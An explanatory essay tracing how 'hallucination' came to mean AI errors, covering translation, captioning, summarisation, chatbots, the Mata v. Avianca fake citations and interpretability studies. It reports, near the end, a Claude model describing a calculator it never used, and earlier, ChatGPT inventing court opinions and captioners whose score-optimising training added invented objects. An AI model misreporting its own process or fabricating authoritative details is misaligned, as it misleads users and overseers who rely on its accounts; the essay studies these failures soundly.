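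Both scores are very poor, but the systems failed in different ways. Given the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the statistical system trained on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around". The neural system trained on software manuals produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." A reader who knows no German can tell that the first translation is wrong, but not the last, because it is a fluent English sentence.

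Koehn and Knowles worried that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign document. They used the phrase once and did not define it. Their complaint was similar to Tait's about FRUMP, that the program had failed and gave no sign of it.

With enough training text of the right kind, neural systems were better, scoring 31.1 against 28.4 in a test from English into Spanish that used all the available data. Koehn and Knowles also trained on small fractions of that data and had each system translate the headline "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". With about 400,000 words of training text, the Spanish was about a coordinating body and the announcement of self-determination. With about six million words, it described a *Syrian* strategy to counter the re-election of Obama. With twice that amount, the translation was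 correct. The Syrian error seems to me the more dangerous kind of the two, because everything around the false word is accurate.

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) later found the same contrast in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*. On unfamiliar text, statistical systems mostly kept the meaning but lost fluency, while neural systems did the reverse. They defined hallucinations as translations that are "fluent but unrelated to the source". Other researchers leave fluency out of the definition, which changes what counts as a hallucination. For example, the neural system trained on laws had translated "Schaue um dich herum" as "Sughum gravecorn", which is unrelated to the source but not fluent, so it counts only if fluency is not required.

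### Breaking a translation with one extra word

Few translations of familiar text are this bad, so Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, set out to provoke them. (Other researchers usually cite this paper under the name of another of its authors, Katherine Lee.) They were after translations "completely untethered from the source material", and their test did not involve asking anyone to read the source. As *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the subject, describes it, the procedure had three steps:

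1. Translate an ordinary German sentence into English, and keep it for the test only if the result is reasonably close to a human translation.
2. Insert one extra token, which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. It goes at the beginning, at the end, just before the last token or somewhere in the middle.
3. Translate the altered sentence. If the result has almost no words in common with the first translation, count it as a hallucination.

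The researchers compared translations using a modified BLEU score that gave full weight to matching words, a weight of 0.8 to matching pairs of words, and none to anything longer. A first translation had to score above 0.09 to stay in the test, and a second one counted as a hallucination if it scored at or below 0.01. This threshold is strict enough that the test is unlikely to count a paraphrase as a hallucination, since a correct translation in different words would normally share at least "the" and a noun or two with the first, but it also means the test misses anything like the Syrian strategy.

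The researchers produced hallucinations from 73 per cent of the sentences when the system always took the likeliest next token, and from 48 per cent when it used beam search, which keeps several partial translations going and picks the best at the end. They had over a thousand ways to disturb each sentence, because the extra token could be a punctuation mark or any of 300 common, rare or in-between words, and could go in any of four places. The percentages are the share of sentences for which at least one of these changes caused a hallucination, so they are a poor guide to how often a user would encounter one. For a small version of the Transformer, the design that chatbots later adopted, the figure was about 15 per cent.

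Adding disturbed sentences to the training data helped more than any other remedy the team tried. But it worked best for the kinds of token and the positions that the training had covered, so the model seems to have learned to handle those particular disturbances more than to avoid hallucinating in general.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for signs of hallucination inside the network. Translation networks have an attention mechanism, which gives each source token a weight every time the network produces an output token. In a normal translation, the weights shift along the source sentence. In a hallucination, the network kept giving most of the weight to the same few tokens.

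Xu, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on Transformers translating English into Chinese in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). They altered 50,000 sentences by misspelling words, capitalising words or inserting a token. This produced 2,200 hallucinations from sentences the system had translated well before they were altered. In one, the system translated a sentence about Republicans living abroad, with a few letters missing, as a notice that administrators may delete comments.

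Attention weights are only an indirect guide to what influenced an output, so Xu and colleagues used a method that traces each prediction back through the layers of the network and divides the credit for it among the inputs. At each step $t$, the shares add up to one:

$$\sum_i R_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}R_t(y_j)=1$$

Here $R_t(x_i)$ is the share belonging to source token $x_i$, and $R_t(y_j)$ is the share belonging to an output token $y_j$ that the system has already produced. The first sum rose slightly when the system hallucinated, whereas it should have fallen if the system had stopped using the source and simply continued its own text. But the source's influence came from fewer tokens and hardly changed from one step to the next.

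That supports Agarwal and colleagues' finding, with one exception. The attention weights agreed with the credit shares when the output was repetitive nonsense, but when it was fluent they suggested a normal translation. Attention is therefore a poor way to detect fluent hallucinations, which are the hardest for a reader to spot.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, traced the damage a single token can do to memorisation. Sentences that a system had memorised, rather than learned to translate, were the most likely to produce hallucinations when altered. They traced hallucinations on unaltered text to bad training data, in which some sentences are paired with translations of other text. Collections gathered automatically from the web contain many such pairs.

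To check, they added 21,000 mismatched pairs to about 160,000 good ones. In one version, 21 German sentences each appeared a thousand times, each time with a different, unrelated translation. When given those sentences again, the system very often got stuck repeating itself. The mismatched pairs had little effect on its BLEU score on an ordinary test set, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem.

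Such failures remained uncommon in ordinary use. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) describes them as much rarer in translation than in summarising or answering questions, possibly because translation is more closed-ended. Someone translating a German sentence has much less choice about what to write than someone captioning a photograph.

### The bench in the caption

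*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) opens with a photograph of a woman on the phone. A leading program of the time captioned it "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench in the photograph.

To count such errors, the researchers devised a score called CHAIR, for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It covers 80 kinds of object that annotators had already labelled in a large photograph collection, Microsoft's COCO. A program first reduces the words of a caption to these kinds, so that "woman" and "player" both become "person", and a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it in the photograph or if any of the human-written captions mentions it. Both checks are needed. People leave things out of captions, and the official label "dining table"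 excludes the coffee tables that most people would simply call tables. There are two versions of the score:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, and one of the three is absent from the image, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. A second program wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which mentions two objects, both present, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 0. For the two captions together, $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5 (20 per cent) and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2 (50 per cent). Lower scores are better, but a caption with the wrong colour, the wrong number of dogs or an invented action would still score 0, because CHAIR measures only whether those 80 kinds of object are present.

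The programs that Rohrbach and colleagues tested mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture in 7.4 to 17.7 per cent of their captions. The standard measures of caption quality often failed to penalise this, because they compare a caption's wording with captions that people wrote for the same picture. A caption that matches enough of those words can score well even if it mentions a bench that isn't there. On one such measure, CIDEr, the caption with the bench scored 0.87 and the accurate one 0.54.

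Programs with better standard scores tended to hallucinate less, but training a program to raise its score directly could make it hallucinate more. For a program called TopDown, this training raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 8.4 to 13.6 per cent. The share rose for three of the five programs trained this way, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for the other.

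In another experiment, the researchers prevented TopDown from naming any of the 80 kinds of object unless it was in the picture. For a photograph of an empty bed, the unblocked program had written "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room". The blocked version wrote "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it" and got a lower CIDEr score.

The errors followed patterns. Nearly all the programs hallucinated dining tables more than any other object, usually after words such as "sitting" or "on top of". Programs also added laptops that weren't there to captions about cats, and surfboards to captions about beaches. To find out where the errors came from, the researchers trained one network to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. One program had captioned a plate of broccoli as including a fork. For that example, the picture network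 predicted a bowl, a carrot and a dining table, while the word network's top prediction was "fork". Among versions of TopDown, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word network's predictions.

The fork came from a prior, just as the eyelids did in Baker and Kanade's enlarged faces. The programs differed mainly in purpose, since an enlargement is supposed to contain more detail than the small picture, while a caption is supposed to mention only what the photograph shows.

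Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions for 500 photographs. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr raised the correlation with these ratings modestly, from 0.28 to 0.32. Perhaps most raters weren't much bothered by an invented object, such as a bench. A blind person who relies on the caption might mind a great deal, although the researchers cite earlier work in which visually impaired people differed over whether they preferred correct captions or complete ones.

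These results are for programs that are long out of date, but researchers still use the score. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) applies CHAIR to 500 COCO photographs, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. The 2018 captions averaged about nine words. A much longer description has many more chances to include an absent object, so $\mathrm{CHAIR}_s$ scores from 2026 aren't comparable with the old ones.

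### Unsupported, and sometimes true

A summary leaves out most of its source and rewords the rest, which makes it harder to decide what the source supports. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, proposed the division that became standard. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds information that the document does not contain. Paraphrases and reasonable inferences don't count as either. Later researchers often define the terms more sharply, using intrinsic for what the source contradicts and extrinsic for what can't be checked against it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides invented objects in captions in roughly this way.

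One of their examples is a BBC article from 2015 about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith, who had just won his party's nomination for mayor of London. It says that he got 70 per cent of the votes and that his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. It doesn't give the year of the election. A summary might contain any of these statements:

| Statement | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
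|---|---|---|
| Goldsmith will contest the London mayoral election | Yes | Yes |
| The election is in 2016 | No (extrinsic) | Yes |
| Sadiq Khan is a former mayor of London | No (intrinsic) | No |
| Goldsmith won 7 per cent of the votes, if the article had misprinted the figure | Yes | No |

The first three statements come from real summaries, and the misprint is hypothetical. The second statement is factual but unfaithful to its source. The last is faithful but not factual, so a program that copied the misprint would summarise the article correctly but still misinform its readers.

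To see how common such cases were, Maynez and colleagues had four programs each write one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Three trained annotators marked any text in the summaries that the article did not support. Between 73 and 79 per cent of summaries contained at least one word that all three marked as hallucinated, and most of the hallucinations were extrinsic.

The annotators also checked the journalists' own summaries by the same definition and found hallucinations in 77 per cent of them, compared with 73 per cent for the best program. The journalists' rate was high because each "summary" was really the introductory sentence above a BBC article, where journalists put facts that they did not repeat below. The programs were trained on about 204,000 such pairs, so they learned to add facts that were not in the article, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge of the story.

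The programs garbled the article's content clearly more often than the journalists did. Between 17 and 20 per cent of the programs' summaries had an intrinsic hallucination, compared with 7 per cent of the journalists'. Even an intrinsic hallucination is not always false. A journalist may write "President Obama" in the summary of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the president's office without connecting the two.

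In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check whether the programs' unfaithful summaries were true. The best program had started from BERT, a language model trained on a large body of general text. Of its 500 summaries, 7.8 per cent were unfaithful but true, compared with 2.6 per cent for a program without such training. Training on general text therefore helped a program add true information, but only roughly one in nine of the best program's summaries with a hallucination were true.

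Maynez and colleagues reported that over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That probably overstates how many individual additions were false, because a summary counted as factual only if everything in it was true. One program correctly added "2016" to a summary, but the whole summary counted as wrong because the program also invented a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin" in the same sentence. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) addresses this by labelling names and other specific items individually in 800 summaries and sorting the unsupported ones into factual and non-factual.

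By 2020, researchers had not agreed on whether a true addition should count against a program. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable if they made a better summary, and pointed out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. The argument against accepting them is mainly practical. Anyone who has the article can check whether a summary is faithful to it, but can't tell from the article that "2016" is right and "Goldwin" is wrong. A reader who wants to rely on the additions has to look them up, so the summary saves little time.

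The standard measure for summaries, ROUGE, had the same weakness as CIDEr. It counts words shared with the journalist's sentence, and its correlation with the annotators' judgement of faithfulness was below 0.2. The correlation was 0.43 for a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. When the researchers used this program to choose among the four programs' summaries, the share of faithful ones rose from 26.9 to 31.5 per cent. But a program can score well on that measure by copying the article's first sentence.

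Maynez and colleagues did not treat the word as purely negative either. They wrote that open-ended generation, such as telling a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text". A few lines later, they used the word for the problem their study set out to measure. They treated hallucination as a fault only when the program had a document to be faithful to.

### Whether language researchers borrowed the word

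The research papers offer little evidence that language researchers took the word "hallucination" from work on enhancing faces and turned it into a criticism. A history that begins with image enhancement, as the one in *AI Hallucinations* does, can give that impression.

Neither Koehn and Knowles nor Maynez and colleagues cite any work on computer vision. Rohrbach and colleagues cite plenty, because captioning is partly a vision problem, but they do not cite Baker and Kanade. Agarwal and colleagues introduce translations untethered from the source with the words "which we term hallucinations", which suggests they thought they were naming something new.

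The papers on text and captions barely cite one another, either. Maynez and colleagues mention none of the other three, though all had appeared by then. They do cite a 2017 paper by Sam Wiseman, Stuart Shieber and Alexander Rush on generating text from tables of data. Xu and colleagues list that paper among the early works on hallucination in language generation. If the usage passed from one paper to another, it did so through a few papers on generating text, and each group seems to have known only some of them.

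People also pick up words from talks and conversations without citing a source, so reference lists don't show every influence. I would most expect this to have happened in captioning, since its researchers moved in the same circles as those who enhanced images. Karpathy worked on captioning too, and Rohrbach and colleagues used a division of the COCO photographs named after him, so he could have known the word from vision before he applied it to text.

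For translation, the simpler explanation is that researchers came up with the term independently. Koehn and Knowles wrote "hallucinated content" without quotation marks, a definition or a citation, apparently expecting readers to understand it as ordinary English.

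## Hallucination as a falsehood stated as fact: chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot about the population of Mars usually gives it no document to translate or summarise. Without a source to compare the answer with, people judge the answer by whether it is true, and this changes which outputs count as hallucinations. The correct election year in the summary about Zac Goldsmith was a hallucination only because the article did not give it, so the same statement from a chatbot would not count as one.

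### From BlenderBot to ChatGPT

Facebook (now Meta) was using the word in this sense by July 2021, when it released the chatbot BlenderBot 2.0. The announcement, Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), said that GPT-3 and the first BlenderBot "infamously hallucinate knowledge", and explained that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". Some later accounts quote the announcement as defining hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true", but those words do not appear in it.

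The announcement treated outdated knowledge as a separate fault from hallucination. GPT-3 still placed the American football player Tom Brady on the New England Patriots, although he had since won the 2021 Super Bowl with another team. Brady had once played for the Patriots, whereas a hallucinated fact may never have been true. Either fault would give a wrong answer to a user who wants to know where Brady plays now.

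Facebook addressed both by letting the chatbot search the internet. One part of BlenderBot 2.0 wrote a search query based on the conversation. The program then placed the results before the conversation and generated a reply from the combined text. In Facebook's tests this cut hallucinations from 9.1 to 3.0 per cent, though the company acknowledged that "some remain".

Searching also gives a chatbot a source again, so its replies can be checked against both the source and the world. It can misreport a correct web page or faithfully repeat a wrong one. Researchers did not always distinguish between the two standards. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, studied chatbots that base their replies on a supplied passage, but described hallucinations as "factually invalid statements". Other researchers working on such chatbots meant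 statements that the available evidence did not support, whether or not they were true.

The trade press picked up the new sense quickly. In August 2021, InfoQ (2021) put "hallucinate" in quotation marks and explained that language models did this by "stating as fact things that are verifiably false".

In November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists find and write up knowledge. According to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*, every output carried the notice "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." Galactica generated all of its output, so the warning helped only readers who already knew that "hallucinate" meant making things up.

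When asked to write a paper about creating avatars, Galactica cited a nonexistent paper and attributed it to two real researchers. A critic quoted by AI Business predicted that the two "will get citations for papers they didn't write" and that real papers would then repeat those citations. The linguist Emily Bender said it was "entirely predictable" that the model would produce fluent text that was wrong. The team behind Galactica paused the demonstration on 17 November, days after launching it, in a statement that thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) suggests that the criticism contributed to the decision, which is likely but unconfirmed.

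OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI reliability, reports that the chatbot reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in less than three months.

### What the definitions require

Dictionaries followed in 2023. Cambridge Dictionary added an AI sense to its entry for "hallucinate" and made it the word of the year. Dictionary.com chose the same word, and *AI Hallucinations* notes that it had recorded a 46 per cent rise in searches for it. The published wordings from 2021 onwards are similar but not equivalent:

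| Source | Wording | Must it be false? | Must it be stated as fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook AI Research, July 2021 | "confidently state information that isn't correct" | Yes | Yes |
| InfoQ, August 2021 | "stating as fact things that are verifiably false" | Yes, and someone must be able to check | Yes |
| Dziri and colleagues, July 2022 | "factually invalid statements" | Yes | No |
| Galactica's warning, November 2022 | "prone to hallucinate text" | Unclear | Unclear |
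| Cambridge Dictionary, 2023 | "produces false information" | Yes | No |
| Dictionary.com, 2023 | false information "contrary to the intent of the user", presented "as if true and factual" | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | "stating incorrect 'facts' with high confidence" | Yes | Yes |

If a chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, but I think the treaty dates from 1921," and the right year is 1922, the reply is a hallucination by Cambridge's wording but not by Facebook's, which requires a confident tone. The difference matters because a reader who sees "I'm not sure" has a reason to check. Tait had made much the same complaint about FRUMP.

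Dictionary.com's definition is the only one in the table that mentions the user's intent. Read literally, Cambridge's would cover a bedtime story about a dragon, even if the user had asked for one, because the story contains false information. The user's intent also distinguishes a false citation from the fingerprints that Mjolsness wanted his network to invent.

None of these definitions mentions a source text or distinguishes a mistake about something real, such as the wrong year for a treaty, from the invention of a treaty that never existed. The best-known chatbot hallucinations are inventions, and the most famous of them came before a federal court.

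### The cases that ChatGPT invented

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because an international treaty, the Montreal Convention, allowed only two years for bringing such a claim. Mata's lawyers needed earlier decisions holding that a bankruptcy could pause the two-year limit. The lawyer who did the research, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts and did not know this area of federal law. He used ChatGPT to look for the decisions.

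The resulting document, filed on 1 March 2023, cited several decisions that did not exist. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's account of the affair, examines one of them in detail. ChatGPT had called it *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.* and given the citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)". This refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The volume exists, but the citation leads to a different case from a different court. The docket number on the fake opinion also belonged to another case. The three judges named on it were real, but one of them sat on the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit.

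The opinion was much less convincing than its citation. It began with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Varghese, then turned to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy changed from one type to another without explanation. The text stopped without reaching a conclusion, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion also relied on at least five other decisions that did not exist as cited. One, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shared its name with a real Supreme Court decision about something else.

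Schwartz had looked for the full *Varghese* opinion and failed to find it. He told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere, and that this one might be unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he said. The details in the citation made that assumption easier. Before chatbots, a lawyer who saw a volume, page, court and year could usually assume that somebody had looked at the decision, because few people would bother to invent all that. A language model can produce these details as easily as any other text. If ChatGPT had written only that some courts agreed with Mata, Schwartz would have had to find out which ones.

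His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document without reading any of the cases. He checked it for style and otherwise trusted a man he had worked with for more than twenty-five years.

The same precise details made the invention easy to expose. Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and the district court could not find them either. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party to a case there since its electronic filing system began in 2010. When the district court ordered copies of the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed excerpts of the invented opinions. They did not begin to admit the truth until 25 May.

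On 22 June Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion, according to the summary in Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). He saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. The lawyers' offence was to file the cases without checking them and then stand by them. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the truth in March or April.

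Castel listed the harm that fake opinions do. The other side wastes time and money exposing them, the client may be deprived of arguments based on real decisions, and judges may suffer for rulings they never wrote. Even the lawyers' counsel accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of a brief defending the lawyers. Castel called the cases "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", and wrote that ChatGPT had "fabricated" them.

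### How often it happens

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris, wanted to know whether such cases were common, so in April 2025 he began a database of court decisions involving AI-generated falsehoods, typically fake citations. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

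With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An allegation from the other side is not enough. The database therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge addressed them.

The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. There were 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200. The latest figures may still rise as older decisions come to light. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

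His explanation is plausible, because lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. But after three years of embarrassing headlines, lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully, and the database doesn't include fake cases that they remove before filing. The falling count therefore can't show how much of the improvement is due to better models. It also can't be converted into an error rate without knowing how many filings AI helped to write.

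Measured hallucination rates depend on what the testers count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, even though the tools retrieved real documents before answering. Magesh and his colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The second kind of error can involve a real case, so their figures are not rates of invented citations. The tools they tested are also too old to represent the leading models of late 2026.

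A chatbot's hallucination rate depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a chatbot gets 60 out of 100 factual questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 10. It gave wrong answers to 30 per cent of all the questions, 33 per cent of those it answered, and 75 per cent of the 40 it did not get right. A company or a journalist could call any of these figures the hallucination rate.

### Why this meaning prevailed

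Researchers have not settled on a definition either. For *AI Hallucinations*, Negar Maleki and two colleagues searched fourteen databases in computing, medicine and other fields for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. Of the 3,753 records they found, 333 defined AI hallucination or took a definition from another paper. The definitions differed even within a single task, such as translation. Across different uses, they described hallucinations variously as factually incorrect, fictional or nonsensical.

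The review is good evidence that people who define the chatbot sense disagree about it, but it cannot show how common that sense was compared with the older one. The researchers were looking for definitions that applied to language models and deliberately left out face hallucination. Their Google Scholar search also returned about 17,000 records, too many to read, so they cut them to 89 by requiring exact phrases.

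A second study, *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2024), looked at specialists. It examined 103 publications on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. It too found no agreement on what the term meant, so the confusion does not come only from doctors and lawyers borrowing a technical word.

The best-supported explanation for the spread of the chatbot sense is the number of people who used ChatGPT. That number has been estimated, and the timing is documented. Maleki and her colleagues "hardly observed" definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT's release, and found them in many fields afterwards. But ChatGPT did not create the meaning, which Facebook and InfoQ had both used in 2021.

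The press also adopted the word. The New York Times ran an article headed "When A.I. Chatbots Hallucinate" on 1 May 2023. It is less clear whether newspapers taught the word to their readers or picked it up from them. Pearson calls it a "wildly evocative term", which might have led editors to prefer it to "factual error" in headlines, but that is conjecture.

False citations did real harm in the Mata case, but the scandal cannot have started this use of "hallucination", because the New York Times headline came seven weeks before the judge's order. The scandal may have helped establish the word, particularly among lawyers, who now have a database of "hallucination cases", but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

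The last explanation is the most speculative. The chatbot sense may have displaced the image sense because the public had never used the image sense much. Baker and Kanade's readers were mostly other researchers, and someone sharpening an old family photograph had little reason to know that researchers would call the new eyelashes hallucinated. If so, most people who learned the chatbot meaning didn't know the earlier technical one. One way to test this would be to count how often each sense appeared in newspapers before 2022.

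## Two objections: that all output is hallucinated, and that the word misleads

As the chatbot sense of "hallucination" spread, people who knew the technology well began objecting to this usage. Some argued that a language model hallucinates all of its output, including the true parts. Others argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for any of it, and proposed replacements ranging from "bullshit" to "undesirable output".

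### Dream machines and blurry copies

Karpathy had written in 2015 about a network hallucinating a web address. In a December 2023 post, written while he was working at OpenAI, he called large language models (LLMs) "dream machines" and said that in a sense "hallucination is all LLMs do" (reproduced in Willison, 2023). In his account, a prompt starts the dream and the model continues it from a hazy memory of its training documents, usually with a useful result. People call the dream a hallucination only when it strays into falsehood, but Karpathy wrote that even then it is "just the LLM doing what it always does".

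The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had made a related point in The New Yorker that February, when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. The JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail in a picture, so a computer displaying the file fills the gaps with something plausible. In Willison's (2023) summary of the comparison, ChatGPT fills its gaps with grammatically correct text, and its users have discovered a "blur" tool for paragraphs. A heavily compressed photograph usually looks bad, which warns the viewer, but a compressed paragraph remains readable, as did the wrong numbers printed by the Xerox copier that Chiang cites.

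*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), posted on the blog Computational Complexity the following week, instead compares a language model to frozen orange juice concentrate. It treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. In this comparison, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from the juice, and generating text adds fresh randomness.

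The two comparisons imply different things about errors. A compressed photograph has an original, so a wrong pixel is a failure to restore it. Juice from concentrate doesn't reproduce any particular glass of juice, and a model that worked purely this way wouldn't restore any particular text. The fake *Varghese* opinion would then be a normal product, a text like those courts write, with nothing in the process to tie it to a real case. The first stage of Mjolsness's fingerprint network worked this way, turning random input into plausible prints.

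Furze (2026) explains in *What are AI hallucinations?* that when many documents repeat a fact, the most probable continuation of a sentence about it is usually true. When a fact is rare or disputed, the most probable continuation is less likely to be true, but the model answers just as fluently.

Pearson uses the same observation to argue that the meaning of "hallucination" in work on images is a better guide to chatbots than its meaning in work on text. In work on text, the word has meant a failure ever since Tait. Most people now treat that failure as an exception to a generally accurate account of the world, but Tait did not; he blamed FRUMP's design. In work on images, the word described the whole process and everything that came out of it. Pearson thinks this sense suits chatbots because all of their output aims at a convincing resemblance, whether or not it matches the facts.

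Pearson also describes the image programs as indifferent to truth, which is less convincing. The description fits Mjolsness's first stage, but Baker and Kanade's formula tied each portrait to its input. Although they called every pixel hallucinated, they still checked the invented pixels against the original photographs to find out which were wrong.

Chatbot users have the same need, because an answer to a lawyer's question can be wrong in a way that a dream can't. According to The Decoder, Karpathy conceded that hallucinations can be a problem in personal assistants, and he saw ways to make assistants more accurate. Nate Angell, who campaigns against the word "hallucination", still wants a separate term for incorrect output. On a podcast by information labs, he warned against putting everything a model produces into "one big undifferentiated basket".

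### Known and unknown names

The same process produces a model's right and wrong answers, but something inside the model may still distinguish them. A weather service makes its good and bad forecasts with the same program, yet it rains more often after a forecast of a 90 per cent chance of rain than after one of 40 per cent. Critics of the word "hallucination" sometimes overlook this. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala writes that a language model always provides an answer and lacks an inherent mechanism for saying "I don't know", but experiments on the insides of models contradict him.

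Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises the person or thing in a question. At each point in a text, a model holds a long list of numbers that represents what it has processed so far. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

$$x\approx b+\sum_k a_k d_k$$

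Here $x$ is the model's list, $d_k$ is one of the patterns (researchers call it a direction), $a_k$ is that pattern's strength, and $b$ is a constant. The strength is zero for most patterns. Some directions became active when the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film, and others when it could not.

A pattern that appears when the model lacks facts might still have no effect on its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a chosen amount of one direction to the list, replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha d_k$, and letting the model continue. By steering the model this way, Ferrando and colleagues could make it refuse questions about people it had facts on, or invent details about unknown people when it would otherwise have refused. The autoencoders had learned their patterns from the base model, before its training as a chatbot, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chatbot.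 Chatbot training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism.

In 2025 Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported a similar mechanism in the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study used attribution graphs, which trace how patterns inside the model, called features, activate or suppress one another to produce a particular output word. In these graphs, the model declined to answer by default. When a question named somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppressed that default and let the model answer.

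When the researchers then asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, Claude declined to answer. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that the model began to make things up when the researchers injected signals of familiarity into it. The same can happen without interference. In one of the study's examples, Andrej Karpathy's name can be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the facts to answer the question.

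Karpathy's account of dream machines leaves out the internal signal a chatbot can have that it doesn't recognise a name. Some hallucinations occur because that signal fails. When the chatbot then answers instead of refusing, his description still fits well enough, because it writes whatever seems probable.

The signal is limited because it reflects whether a name is familiar, not whether a sentence is true. A model can recognise a treaty and still give the wrong year. The signal also responds to things other than knowledge. In another experiment on a Claude Haiku model, a request to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature for a question the model could normally answer. The tracing method is also incomplete. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, an online summary of the 2025 study, the graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25 per cent of prompts. The researchers checked their findings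 by suppressing or injecting features, as they did with Michael Batkin, which is better evidence than a graph alone. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old and fairly small model, and the details may differ in current ones.

### The case for "bullshit"

In the same study, the researchers used a term from philosophy, "bullshitting", for another kind of failure. Claude had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot do directly. In its written reasoning, it described using a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, though the method might have missed one. For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64.

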